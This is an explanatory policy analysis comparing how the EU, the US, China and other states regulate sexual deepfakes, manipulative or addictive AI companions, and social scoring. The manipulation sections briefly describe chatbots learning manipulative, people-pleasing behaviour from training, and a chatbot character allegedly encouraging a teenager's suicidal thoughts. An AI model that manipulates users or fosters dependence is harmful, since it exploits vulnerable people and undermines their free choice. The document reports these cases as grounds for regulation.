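The main federal law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Senate passed it without opposition and the House by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a "digital forgery". A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication caused harm or was intended to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

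The American test is narrower than the European one. The EU's ban covers audio and does not require the fake to fully match the person's real appearance, so a believable but imperfect fake could meet the European test but not the American one.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this. According to Shultz and colleagues, the UK also has a 48-hour rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A victim in the EU may therefore wait longer than one in the US for a platform to remove the same image.

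Civil liberties groups opposed the removal rule, arguing that 48 hours gives a small website too little time to check whether a complaint is genuine. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and sets no penalty for false complaints, so the safest course for a platform is to delete whatever someone reports. The objection is serious because a politician could use the procedure against satire. The criminal offences require much more proof and are easier to defend.

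Those offences applied as soon as Trump signed the Act. Prosecutors won their first conviction in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to publishing digital forgeries, among other crimes.

The Act does not cover the tools, so a company can release an undressing app without breaking it. It also does not prohibit making a sexual deepfake of an adult and never showing it to anyone. Other laws can sometimes apply. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of several popular nudification sites under California's law against unfair competition.

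American law on child abuse images is older and stricter, but free speech limits it. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down part of a ban on "virtual" child pornography because no child is abused in making it. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene images of child abuse, whether or not the child exists. Federal law separately forbids altering a picture of a real child to make it sexual. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children at home. The judge relied on a 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material, but let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

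### China bans obscenity in general

China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid obscene and pornographic content, whoever appears in it. Its rules on synthetic media forbid using the technology to make or spread anything that other laws prohibit. They also require face- and voice-editing services to tell users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. The Civil Code lets people sue over a faked likeness. Consent therefore matters in Chinese law too, but a sexual image can be illegal even if everyone in it agreed.

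The heaviest penalties in China come from its Criminal Law. Producing or spreading obscene material for profit carries up to three years in prison in ordinary cases and up to life in the most serious ones. Spreading it without a profit motive carries up to two years if the circumstances are serious. The law exempts works of artistic value and medical or scientific works. Courts punish material involving minors more heavily, but unlike the EU and the United States, China has no separate offence of possessing it.

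Two cases show how prosecutors use these laws. In 2024 state media reported that Beijing prosecutors had charged a technician who used AI to remove women's clothes in photographs and sold nearly 7,000 of the images. The charge was spreading obscene material for profit, although the women had obviously not consented. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to four years and eighteen months in prison respectively for producing obscene material for profit. The material was text conversations between paying users and fictional characters. The developers appealed.

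The EU's new bans would not apply to Alien Chat, because no identifiable person appeared in the conversations. But Chinese obscenity law can protect victims less than its severity suggests. Under a 2004 judicial interpretation, selling obscene pictures usually becomes a crime at 200 pictures, or at set levels of income, clicks or members. A man who sends one fake nude of a former girlfriend to her colleagues may fall far short of these thresholds. The police could still detain him for a few days under public order law, and in a serious case a court could convict him of insult or defamation.

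### The UN cybercrime treaty

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the closest thing to a worldwide agreement on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. China, Russia, the UK and the EU were among the roughly 70 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign there. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

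Article 14 requires members to criminalise making, distributing and possessing child sexual abuse material online. It lets them limit the offence to material that shows an existing person, so a country could join and leave wholly synthetic images legal. This option makes it easier for countries with strong free speech protections to join, but it weakens the rule on synthetic images, where AI has changed the problem most.

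Article 16 covers intimate images of adults shared without their consent. It defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private when it was made. This clearly includes a leaked private video, but a deepfake fits the definition poorly because nobody recorded the scene it shows. Members can pass broader laws, but a government that ignored deepfakes could plausibly argue that it had met its duty.

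A UN protocol of 2000 on the sale of children requires its members to criminalise producing and distributing child pornography, which it defines as any representation of a child in real or simulated sexual activity "by whatever means". That definition is broad enough to cover synthetic images. China and the United States both ratified the protocol in 2002, two decades before image generators became common.

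### Consent or public morality

In Europe and America, the laws on adult deepfakes protect the person in the picture. The European Parliament and Council call non-consensual intimate material a form of sexual violence and refer to the victim's dignity and autonomy. Chinese obscenity law protects public morality, so the wishes of the person shown matter much less. However, the United States also has obscenity laws, which prosecutors rarely use over material showing consenting adults. Indonesia bans pornography generally, but its communications minister cited human rights and dignity to justify blocking Grok.

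Suppose an actress signs a contract allowing a studio to generate a realistic, explicit video of her, and the studio sells it to adults. The European ban does not apply, because she gave specific consent. The toolmaker may also design its product for such videos if it has a reliable way to collect and prove consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply either. In China the sale is illegal even with the contract, and it becomes a crime once it passes the thresholds.

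| Act | EU | US federal law | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an app made to undress people without consent | Banned | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Operator risks prosecution for obscenity |
| Publishing a realistic explicit fake of an adult without consent | Member states must criminalise it by June 2027 if serious harm is likely | Crime if it causes harm or the publisher intends harm | Illegal; a crime above set thresholds |
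| Selling the same image with the person's consent | Outside the AI Act's ban | Legal unless obscene | Illegal; a crime above set thresholds |
| Distributing a realistic sexual image of a child who does not exist | Crime | Crime if obscene | Illegal; a crime above lower thresholds |

The governments agree most on prohibiting the distribution of sexual images of children. They also disapprove of publishing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, but Chinese law may treat a single picture as a minor offence, and American law does not target the app used to make it. Only the EU has a ban written specifically for the tools that make such images.

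### Why agreement came easily

Most countries had punished the distribution of child abuse images for decades, and many already had laws against obscenity or the sharing of private photographs. Legislators could extend these laws to AI-generated images by changing a definition. Legislators who want to ban manipulative AI or social scoring have no similar laws to extend, so they have to define a new offence.

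The victims are also identifiable. A woman can show a court the fake and the photograph it was made from, and most voters can see what is wrong without a theory of AI risk. Few respectable companies wanted to defend undressing apps. Makers of general-purpose models had more to lose, and the EU asked them only for reasonable safeguards.

Most importantly, governments gave up almost nothing by banning sexual deepfakes. Police forces want facial recognition and armies want autonomous weapons, but few agencies need sexual deepfakes. In the 1950s, however, the CIA reportedly made a pornographic film with an actor meant to resemble Indonesia's President Sukarno. The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts authorised intelligence activities, and the AI Act's national security exemption applies to its ban too.

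## Manipulative AI and the protection of children

Advertisers, campaigners and charities try to change people's minds, mostly legally, so a ban on manipulative AI has to define when influence becomes illegal. The EU's ban requires significant harm. China goes further and forbids companies from making users emotionally dependent. American states have mostly avoided defining this and instead regulate what a chatbot does when its user is a child or talks about suicide.

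### What counts as manipulation in the EU

The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies only when there is a forbidden technique, distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a plausible causal link must also connect the three.

The forbidden techniques are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works outside a person's awareness, for example by showing an image too briefly to notice. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information. "Purposefully manipulative" is harder to define, but the Commission applies it to techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice.

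Despite the word "purposefully", the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. For example, a chatbot can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or from training that rewards it for pleasing human raters. If the behaviour is incidental, the provider does not breach the ban as long as it took appropriate precautions. Ordinary chatbot errors usually don't count as deception if the provider warned users about them and built in safeguards.

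The distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, a test that the Commission borrows from EU consumer law. This test works better for an advertisement that thousands of people see than for a chatbot that adapts every message to one user, so the Commission also allows regulators to consider the effect on a particular individual.

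The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. Bruises generally do not count as significant harm, but encouraging someone to commit suicide does. The Future of Privacy Forum cites an example from the guidelines that falls outside the ban: a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends matching songs, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The service influences people's emotions but is unlikely to harm them seriously.

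### Exploiting age, disability or poverty

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The ban also depends on distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators do not have to show that the system impaired a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions.

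One example it gives of a banned product is an AI toy that offers children digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and times its rewards unpredictably to encourage compulsive play. Toys and games that only hold a child's attention remain legal.

Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely. Regulators would have to judge an app that exploits lonely adults under the general ban on manipulation. The guidelines discuss companion apps that make users emotionally dependent, but they link this dependence to serious consequences such as suicidal behaviour. An adult who spends every evening with an AI partner and is otherwise well probably has no case under Article 5.

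The Commission's guidelines may have contributed to the lack of enforcement in the first year. They say the bans should be read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. Data protection law has proved easier to use. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the American company behind the AI companion app Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no effective age checks. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone.

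### China's rules on addiction and dependence

China's first rule of this kind concerned feeds and shopping apps. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms forbid companies to use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rule protects adults as well as children, and regulators do not have to show significant harm. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, the provisions also require a button to turn off personalised recommendations and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's preferences or habits.

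Rules on AI companions followed four years later. The draft dates from 27 December 2025 (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*). The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The measures apply to services in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide "ongoing emotional interaction". Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

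Some of the prohibitions protect users of every age. Companies may not pander to users so much that they become dependent, or manipulate their emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They also may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.

Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to a child under 14. Companies must also try to identify minors and switch them to a mode that has time limits and lets parents block characters and restrict spending.

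If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must send calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The service must also display a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems dependent, it must show a pop-up stating that the conversation is AI-generated.

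The final rules are stricter about children than the draft but easier on companies. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, describe the draft:

| Issue | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's permission | Forbidden |
| User clearly raises self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | The company must help and alert a contact |
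| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Forbidden | No specific ban; companies must give guidance and risk warnings |
| Training models on users' chats | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |

Singer and Sheehan had expected the data rule to change, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make a crisis worse.

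The Chinese government does not oppose AI companionship as such. Its interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services include an article encouraging companies to expand into childcare and companionship for the elderly (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

### How adults lost their AI partners

The new rules let adults have AI partners, but many adults still lost theirs. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the two largest chatbot apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down user-created characters around the July deadline, with about ten days' notice. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March, and Qwen had 166 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had shut down its characters on 30 June.

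*'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman, cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. The companies seem to have decided that removing every character was safer than working out which ones caused dependence. Their caution may come from regulators' power to suspend a service, because the fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and are too small to explain it.

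The shutdown may not have reduced dependence much. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to Maoxiang, its app for conversations with AI characters. Just Security also notes that smaller companion apps kept running. Maoxiang has a strict mode for minors, in which a Beijing newspaper found only four characters left, including a physics teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese, but a child can avoid it by registering with an adult's phone or identity number.

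The experts whom Fu interviewed attribute the rules to suicides in the United States and to China's habit of regulating early. Some users suspect instead that the government wants women to give up AI boyfriends and have children. The rules fit that explanation less well, because they forbid virtual partners only to minors, whom a campaign for more births would hardly target first. Chinese officials also had evidence of a problem at home. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI, not to real people, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

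### American states regulate companion chatbots

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims a chatbot makes to sell something. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. Just Security reports that nearly a year later the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement.

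California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. For users they know are minors, operators must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexually explicit material. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

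New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol. It requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, for adults as well as children. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California considered going further. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users engaged, similar to those in the European Commission's example of an addictive game, but legislators removed the clause. The month he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom feared that the bill would in effect ban minors from using companion chatbots.

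Oregon and Washington have come closer to regulating manipulation itself. Their laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, cover reward loops and messages in which a chatbot acts as though the user is abandoning it, but only when the user is a minor.

Since January 2026, Texas's AI law has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage self-harm, violence against others or crime. The same law bans social scoring by government. The attorney general enforces it and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The ban on encouraging harm is easy to understand, but very few companies will probably break it, because hardly anyone builds a chatbot in order to make its users hurt themselves. Legislators were alarmed by a different kind of case. After a Florida teenager's suicide, his mother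 sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that a chatbot character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. She did not need to show that anyone had designed it to do so. The companies later settled.

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. On that point it resembles the Chinese rules more than California's law.

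### The White House exempts child safety, partly

In his December 2025 order against "onerous" state AI laws, President Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety.

The exemption applies only to the proposed federal law. The order's instructions to identify onerous state laws and challenge them in court contain no exception for children. The order also singles out state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate free speech rights. A company could try that argument against a rule that requires a chatbot to keep reminding adults that it is not human. But the exemption suggests the White House knows that challenging a suicide-prevention protocol would be politically awkward.

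### Agreement on children, disagreement about adults

All three systems restrict AI that encourages self-harm, and all give children extra protection. Their rules differ much more for adults who are not in crisis.

| Conduct | EU AI Act | China | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Banned if it uses a forbidden technique and the other conditions are met | Banned | Texas bans it if intentional; California and New York require preventive protocols |
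| Virtual partner for a minor | Legal unless it exploits the child and serious harm is likely | Banned | Legal under SB 243, with safeguards |
| Making an adult emotionally dependent | Banned only if serious harm is likely and the other conditions are met | Banned | No specific ban in California or New York |
| Getting an adult to overspend | Banned only if serious harm is likely and the other conditions are met | Banned if an algorithm induces it | Illegal if unfair or deceptive |

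The duties differ even on self-harm. A Chinese company must alert a user's guardian or emergency contact, while an American one generally refers the user to a crisis service. The Chinese approach may save someone who would never call a helpline, but it could discourage people from confiding in a chatbot if they fear their family will find out.

The systems also define vulnerability differently. American chatbot laws single out minors, China's rules single out minors and the elderly, and the EU adds disability and poverty. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Chinese rules for using too simple a test and argues that regulators should also consider a user's mental state. For example, a severely depressed man of 40 might need more protection than a healthy woman of 70.

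Europe and America both allow honest emotional persuasion in advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's ban does not cover AI that appeals to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. American courts give truthful advertising some protection as free speech. China's ban on algorithms that cause overspending has no exception for accurate information, so a shopping app could violate it even if all its claims were true.

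There is even less agreement on persuasion by the state. The EU's ban applies to public authorities, so a health ministry could not use a harmful manipulative chatbot, although intelligence agencies can rely on the national security exemption. China's companion rules set no separate limit on government persuasion. The article that forbids emotional manipulation also requires companies to follow the party's line, by forbidding content that violates "socialist core values". The American chatbot laws cover companion products, not government messaging.

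### Is "manipulation" too vague to enforce?

Critics of these bans argue that nobody can reliably tell manipulation from persuasion, friendship or good salesmanship. For example, a chatbot that checks in every morning might help one user avoid depression but keep another from spending time with real friends. A company cannot obey a rule if it does not know what the rule forbids, and a vague rule lets a regulator punish whomever it likes.

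The EU limits its ban on manipulative AI to cases involving harm and provides pages of examples. This protects ordinary businesses but makes cases hard to prove. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the threshold high and parts of the test highly subjective, particularly whether a technique affected how someone formed opinions or values. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the EU's courts will make the final decision on what the ban means once a case reaches them.

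American states mostly regulate things that are easier to check than manipulation. A court can establish whether a chatbot showed a reminder after three hours or whether the company had a suicide protocol. But a chatbot can meet all these requirements and still beg an adult user not to log off.

China combines measurable duties, such as the two-hour reminder, with very broad prohibitions. The wording on dependence can be read in two ways. In Latham & Watkins' translation, the rule covers pandering that causes dependence "and" damages real relationships, while Just Security treats the two harms as alternatives. On the first reading, making a user addicted would not violate the rule if their relationships were unharmed. 董 and 汪 want a clearer definition of the services covered, followed by a list.

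Chinese regulators often leave such details to technical standards. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that drafts them, for deciding when a conversation becomes an "emotional interaction". It would count as one if at least two of these were true:

- the AI is actively recognising the user's emotions
- what it recognises affects its answers
- it speaks in a structured, empathetic style

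Engineers could test for these features, which makes the proposal more precise than the regulation. But Hong made the proposal before the final rules exempted work assistants, and its criteria are broad. An AI office assistant that notices a worker's frustration and answers more gently would meet the first two criteria.

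## Social scoring

Social scoring is easier for governments to condemn than manipulation is, because almost none of them admit to wanting it. The EU, Texas and Kazakhstan have banned it in similar wording, and China accepted UNESCO's statement against it. But these bans don't cover most existing scoring systems, and the EU's would not cover most of what China calls its social credit system.

### What the EU ban covers

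Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It prohibits using such a system only if the score leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. Selling a system intended for this is also illegal, even before it harms anyone.

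The European Commission interprets most of these terms broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Worse treatment does not have to cause any particular harm, so singling people out for extra inspections can be enough. The ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the AI's score plays a sufficiently important part in it.

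In one of the Commission's examples, a town uses AI to rate how trustworthy its residents are and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Residents lose points for returning library books late or putting rubbish out on the wrong day. In another example, a life insurer obtains unrelated spending data from a bank and uses AI to set premiums based on that data.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal would not have covered the insurer, because it banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf. The final ban covers companies too. When regulators investigate, the provider and the deployer must show that the scoring is legitimate and uses only relevant data, so these cases should be easier to bring than manipulation cases.

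### What remains legal in Europe

Banks may still score borrowers on their income, spending and debts. A car insurer may charge more if a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, and an online shop may give faster refunds to customers who rarely return things. Police may score people using data from many parts of their lives, if the data are relevant to crime and any resulting treatment is proportionate. The ban normally doesn't cover passengers' ratings of drivers or scores given to companies.

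Other rules restrict some of the scoring that remains legal. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and EU consumer credit law forbids lenders from taking information from social networks. The Future of Privacy Forum also points to a ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Data protection law gives people rights against such decisions.

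Whether scoring is legal therefore depends mostly on which data are relevant, and governments have some influence over that. If a national law specifies which data a welfare agency may use to detect fraud, the agency has a good argument that its scoring is lawful. However, a court can overturn the national law if it does not comply with EU law.

By early 2026, no one had announced any enforcement of the social scoring ban or the rest of Article 5. Regulators and courts have, however, used older laws to stop similar systems, though the governments running them didn't call them social scoring. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authority €3.7 million over a blacklist of about 270,000 possible fraudsters. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government databases to find likely welfare cheats. Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed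 people after its constitutional court ruled against it.

### What China's social credit system is

Fulcrum's *Beyond the Points*, an article from a Singapore research institute, describes China's social credit system as a fragmented set of blacklists, "redlists" for good behaviour, and penalties that several agencies apply together. The main parts are a court blacklist of debtors, regulators' files on companies, and local experiments. Much of the system runs on ordinary databases that officials fill in, and it does not give each citizen a single score made by AI.

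China's Supreme People's Court has run the debtors' list since 2013. It lists people and companies that could obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay, but do not. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools.

Chinese regulators keep separate lists of companies that break rules on matters such as tax, food safety or wages. Interesse reports in *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that businesses the authorities classify as seriously dishonest lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings.

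Local experiments came closest to the popular image of China's social credit system. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. It later made participation voluntary. In December 2020 the central government told local officials that they could blacklist or punish people only on a legal basis, and it has since published national lists of the data and penalties they may use.

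The latest general guideline dates from 31 March 2025 and contains 23 measures. China's State Council says the guideline aims to create a system with unified rules for "all types of entities", which according to Beijing Review means government departments, companies, social organisations, individuals and the courts. A newer document covers only companies. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reports that the government will standardise how agencies evaluate companies, partly to help small firms get loans.

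China still has no national social credit law. The government published a draft on 14 November 2022, but the law firm CMS knew of no progress since, and NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026. Ministries have continued to regulate social credit without the law. Under rules in force since April 2026, companies can apply to have negative records removed, a process that CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* calls "credit repair".

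### How many people it affects

The Financial Times reported in late 2023 that the debtors' list held about 8.5 million people, up from 5.7 million in early 2020. The 2023 figure is roughly 0.6% of China's population. According to the Supreme People's Court, courts added about 2.5 million names in 2024 and removed about 2.8 million through credit repair.

The best-known figures come from the government's credit information centre, which reported that in 2018 the system blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets. Many newspapers reported these as numbers of people, but one debtor could be blocked many times.

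According to the same report, the system made 3.5 million people and companies pay taxes or debts that year. The list probably makes some debtors pay, since a businessman who cannot fly has a strong reason to settle. But the government did not compare listed debtors with similar unlisted ones, so nobody can tell how many would have paid anyway.

In 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in China, and 80% approved of social credit systems. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the government, and some were probably thinking of commercial schemes that reward reliable customers.

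The system can also silence critics. The journalist Liu Hu found in 2017 that he could not book a flight because a court had put him on the debtors' list after he lost a defamation case. He had no social score, and the court did not need AI to bar him from flying.

### Which parts the EU would forbid

Article 5 of the AI Act would probably not forbid the debtors' list, because the Act applies only to systems that infer something from data. A court clerk can list people who have ignored a judgment without inferring anything.

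The case would be harder to judge if courts used AI to choose which debtors to list. A ban on flying because of an unpaid debt looks like punishment in an unrelated context. Chinese officials could reply that the contexts are related, because someone who can afford to fly can afford to pay the creditor. This is a reasonable defence of a ban on first-class travel, but not of keeping a debtor's child out of a school that a grandparent is paying for.

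The EU ban does not cover the company files because it protects only people. An exception applies if a company's score combines ratings of individuals and directly affects them. The owner of a blacklisted Chinese company can also face personal restrictions, but the exception would not apply if these follow from the company's violations rather than from a rating of the owner.

Local points schemes are the most likely to be illegal in Europe. The scheme in the Commission's imaginary town is very similar to Rongcheng's early one, although the EU would have to show that an AI system played a significant part in the scores. The Commission notes that the ban may cover even schemes that only give rewards, because treating some people preferentially means treating others less favourably.

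The Commission's guidelines also describe a government that rates all its citizens on their shopping, friendships and online activity and makes it harder for those with low scores to travel or rent a flat. Many Westerners think China has such a system. The EU has clearly banned it, but would have much more trouble banning the system China actually has.

China's own AI rules do not ban social scoring. Its 2021 data protection law gives people the right to refuse a decision that significantly affects them if a machine alone made it. That right would offer some protection against a fully automated score, but not against a blacklist that a judge approves.

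### Texas bans scoring by government

The United States has no federal ban on social scoring. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates credit reports and background checks, and requires lenders and employers to tell people when a report has counted against them. Companies may score people if they follow the Act's rules.

Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, an AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI that gives people a social score leading to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Legislators took this almost directly from the EU. The first version even included the EU's phrase "over a certain period of time", which the final law leaves out. The law adds a ban on scores that may violate a person's constitutional or other legal rights.

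The agency must also have intended to assign a score, though it need not have intended any harm. This intent is easier to prove than the intent required by the same law's ban on encouraging self-harm, because an agency that buys a scoring system can hardly deny that it wanted scores.

The Texas ban applies to far fewer kinds of organizations than the European one. It covers state agencies, counties and cities, but excludes hospital districts and public universities, and it cannot bind the federal government. It also does not apply to companies, so the life insurer in the Commission's example would not violate it, though insurance or privacy laws might stop the insurer.

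Texas's ban carries a fine of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the offender could have fixed in the 60-day grace period, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, so someone who loses a benefit because of an illegal score cannot sue under the law. The attorney general's office normally represents state agencies in court, so enforcing the ban against an agency would mean acting against its own client. A court may not be able to fine state agencies at all, because Texas law generally protects the state from lawsuits unless a statute clearly removes that protection.

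### Kazakhstan copies the ban and adds an exception

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). Article 17 of the law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025), prohibits AI systems that assess and classify people over time by their social behaviour or their "known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". The EU's wording is "known, inferred or predicted".

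The Kazakh ban is stricter than the European one in two ways. It doesn't require proof that the score led to worse treatment, so an AI credit score could be illegal even if the bank used relevant data and treated the customer fairly. It also forbids creating such a system, which makes it a capability ban as written, whereas the EU exempts research.

Kazakhstan's ban on social scoring has an exception for "cases provided for by the laws" of the country. An earlier version of the bill had no such exception, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI*. Without the exception, the ban might have outlawed ordinary lending and some welfare work. For example, since 2022 the government has sorted families into five groups by how well off they are, partly to find people who need help and have not asked for it.

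Kazakhstan's AI law sets no conditions on its exception for scoring authorised by law, so parliament could authorise a general loyalty score for every citizen. The EU also allows scoring that national law authorises, but it requires relevant data and proportionate treatment.

The penalties, which the AI law leaves to other statutes, are also weaker than the prohibition. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes a new offence that covers either failing to disclose AI-generated content or using AI in a way that causes harm. A company that scores people illegally may therefore escape a fine until someone can prove harm. It must still deal with the violation at once, if necessary by shutting the system down.

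### Vietnam removes the ban

Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. It takes many of its concepts from the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*. However, the list of prohibited acts in Article 7 does not mention social scoring, according to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

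A Vietnamese draft law from September 2025 banned "social credit scoring that leads to unfair discrimination", according to the law firm DFDL's guide *Vietnam*. The science minister presented a new draft to legislators on 17 November, and its list of banned systems, as reported in The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*, no longer included social credit scoring. Several other bans found in European law had also been dropped.

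| EU ban | Kazakhstan | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Banned, with no requirement that the harm be significant | Banned if intentional, systematic and seriously harmful |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Banned | Banned |
| Social scoring | Banned unless a law allows it | Not banned |
| Predicting crime from profiles alone | Not banned | Not banned |
| Untargeted scraping of faces | No specific ban; data laws apply | No specific ban; data laws apply |
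| Emotion recognition at work and school | Banned everywhere without consent, unless a law allows it | Not banned |
| Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | Banned if used to discriminate | Not banned |
| Live biometric identification by police | Not banned | Not banned |

Vietnam kept the bans that mostly restrain fraudsters and companies but dropped those that would have restrained the police. It also added a ban on AI-generated falsehoods that could seriously harm national security or public order. The law does not apply to AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography.

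In the month the AI law passed, Vietnam's police ministry proposed rating citizens. Tuoi Tre's *Vietnam police put forward points-based digital citizen ratings with tax, fee incentives* (2025) reports that people would collect points on VNeID, the state identity app. Those with at least 350 points would become "active digital citizens", those with 100 to 349 would be "basic", and the rest would have no rank. A complete profile would be worth 100 points, and people could earn more by using online services or commenting on draft laws.

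There is no direct evidence that the government dropped the ban to allow the score. The September draft would have banned only scoring that led to unfair discrimination, and the ministry could have argued that its scheme did not. SGGP's *Ministry introduces draft resolution on developing digital citizens* reports that officials promised not to use the ratings to punish people or limit their rights.

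Vietnam's proposal to score citizens through the VNeID app was unpopular. *Scoring Citizens via VNeID* (The Vietnamese, 2026) describes anger on social media and doubts about whether the plan was constitutional. Fulcrum warned that discounts for frequent users could become a mild form of coercion, since people without the skills or trust to use the app would pay more.

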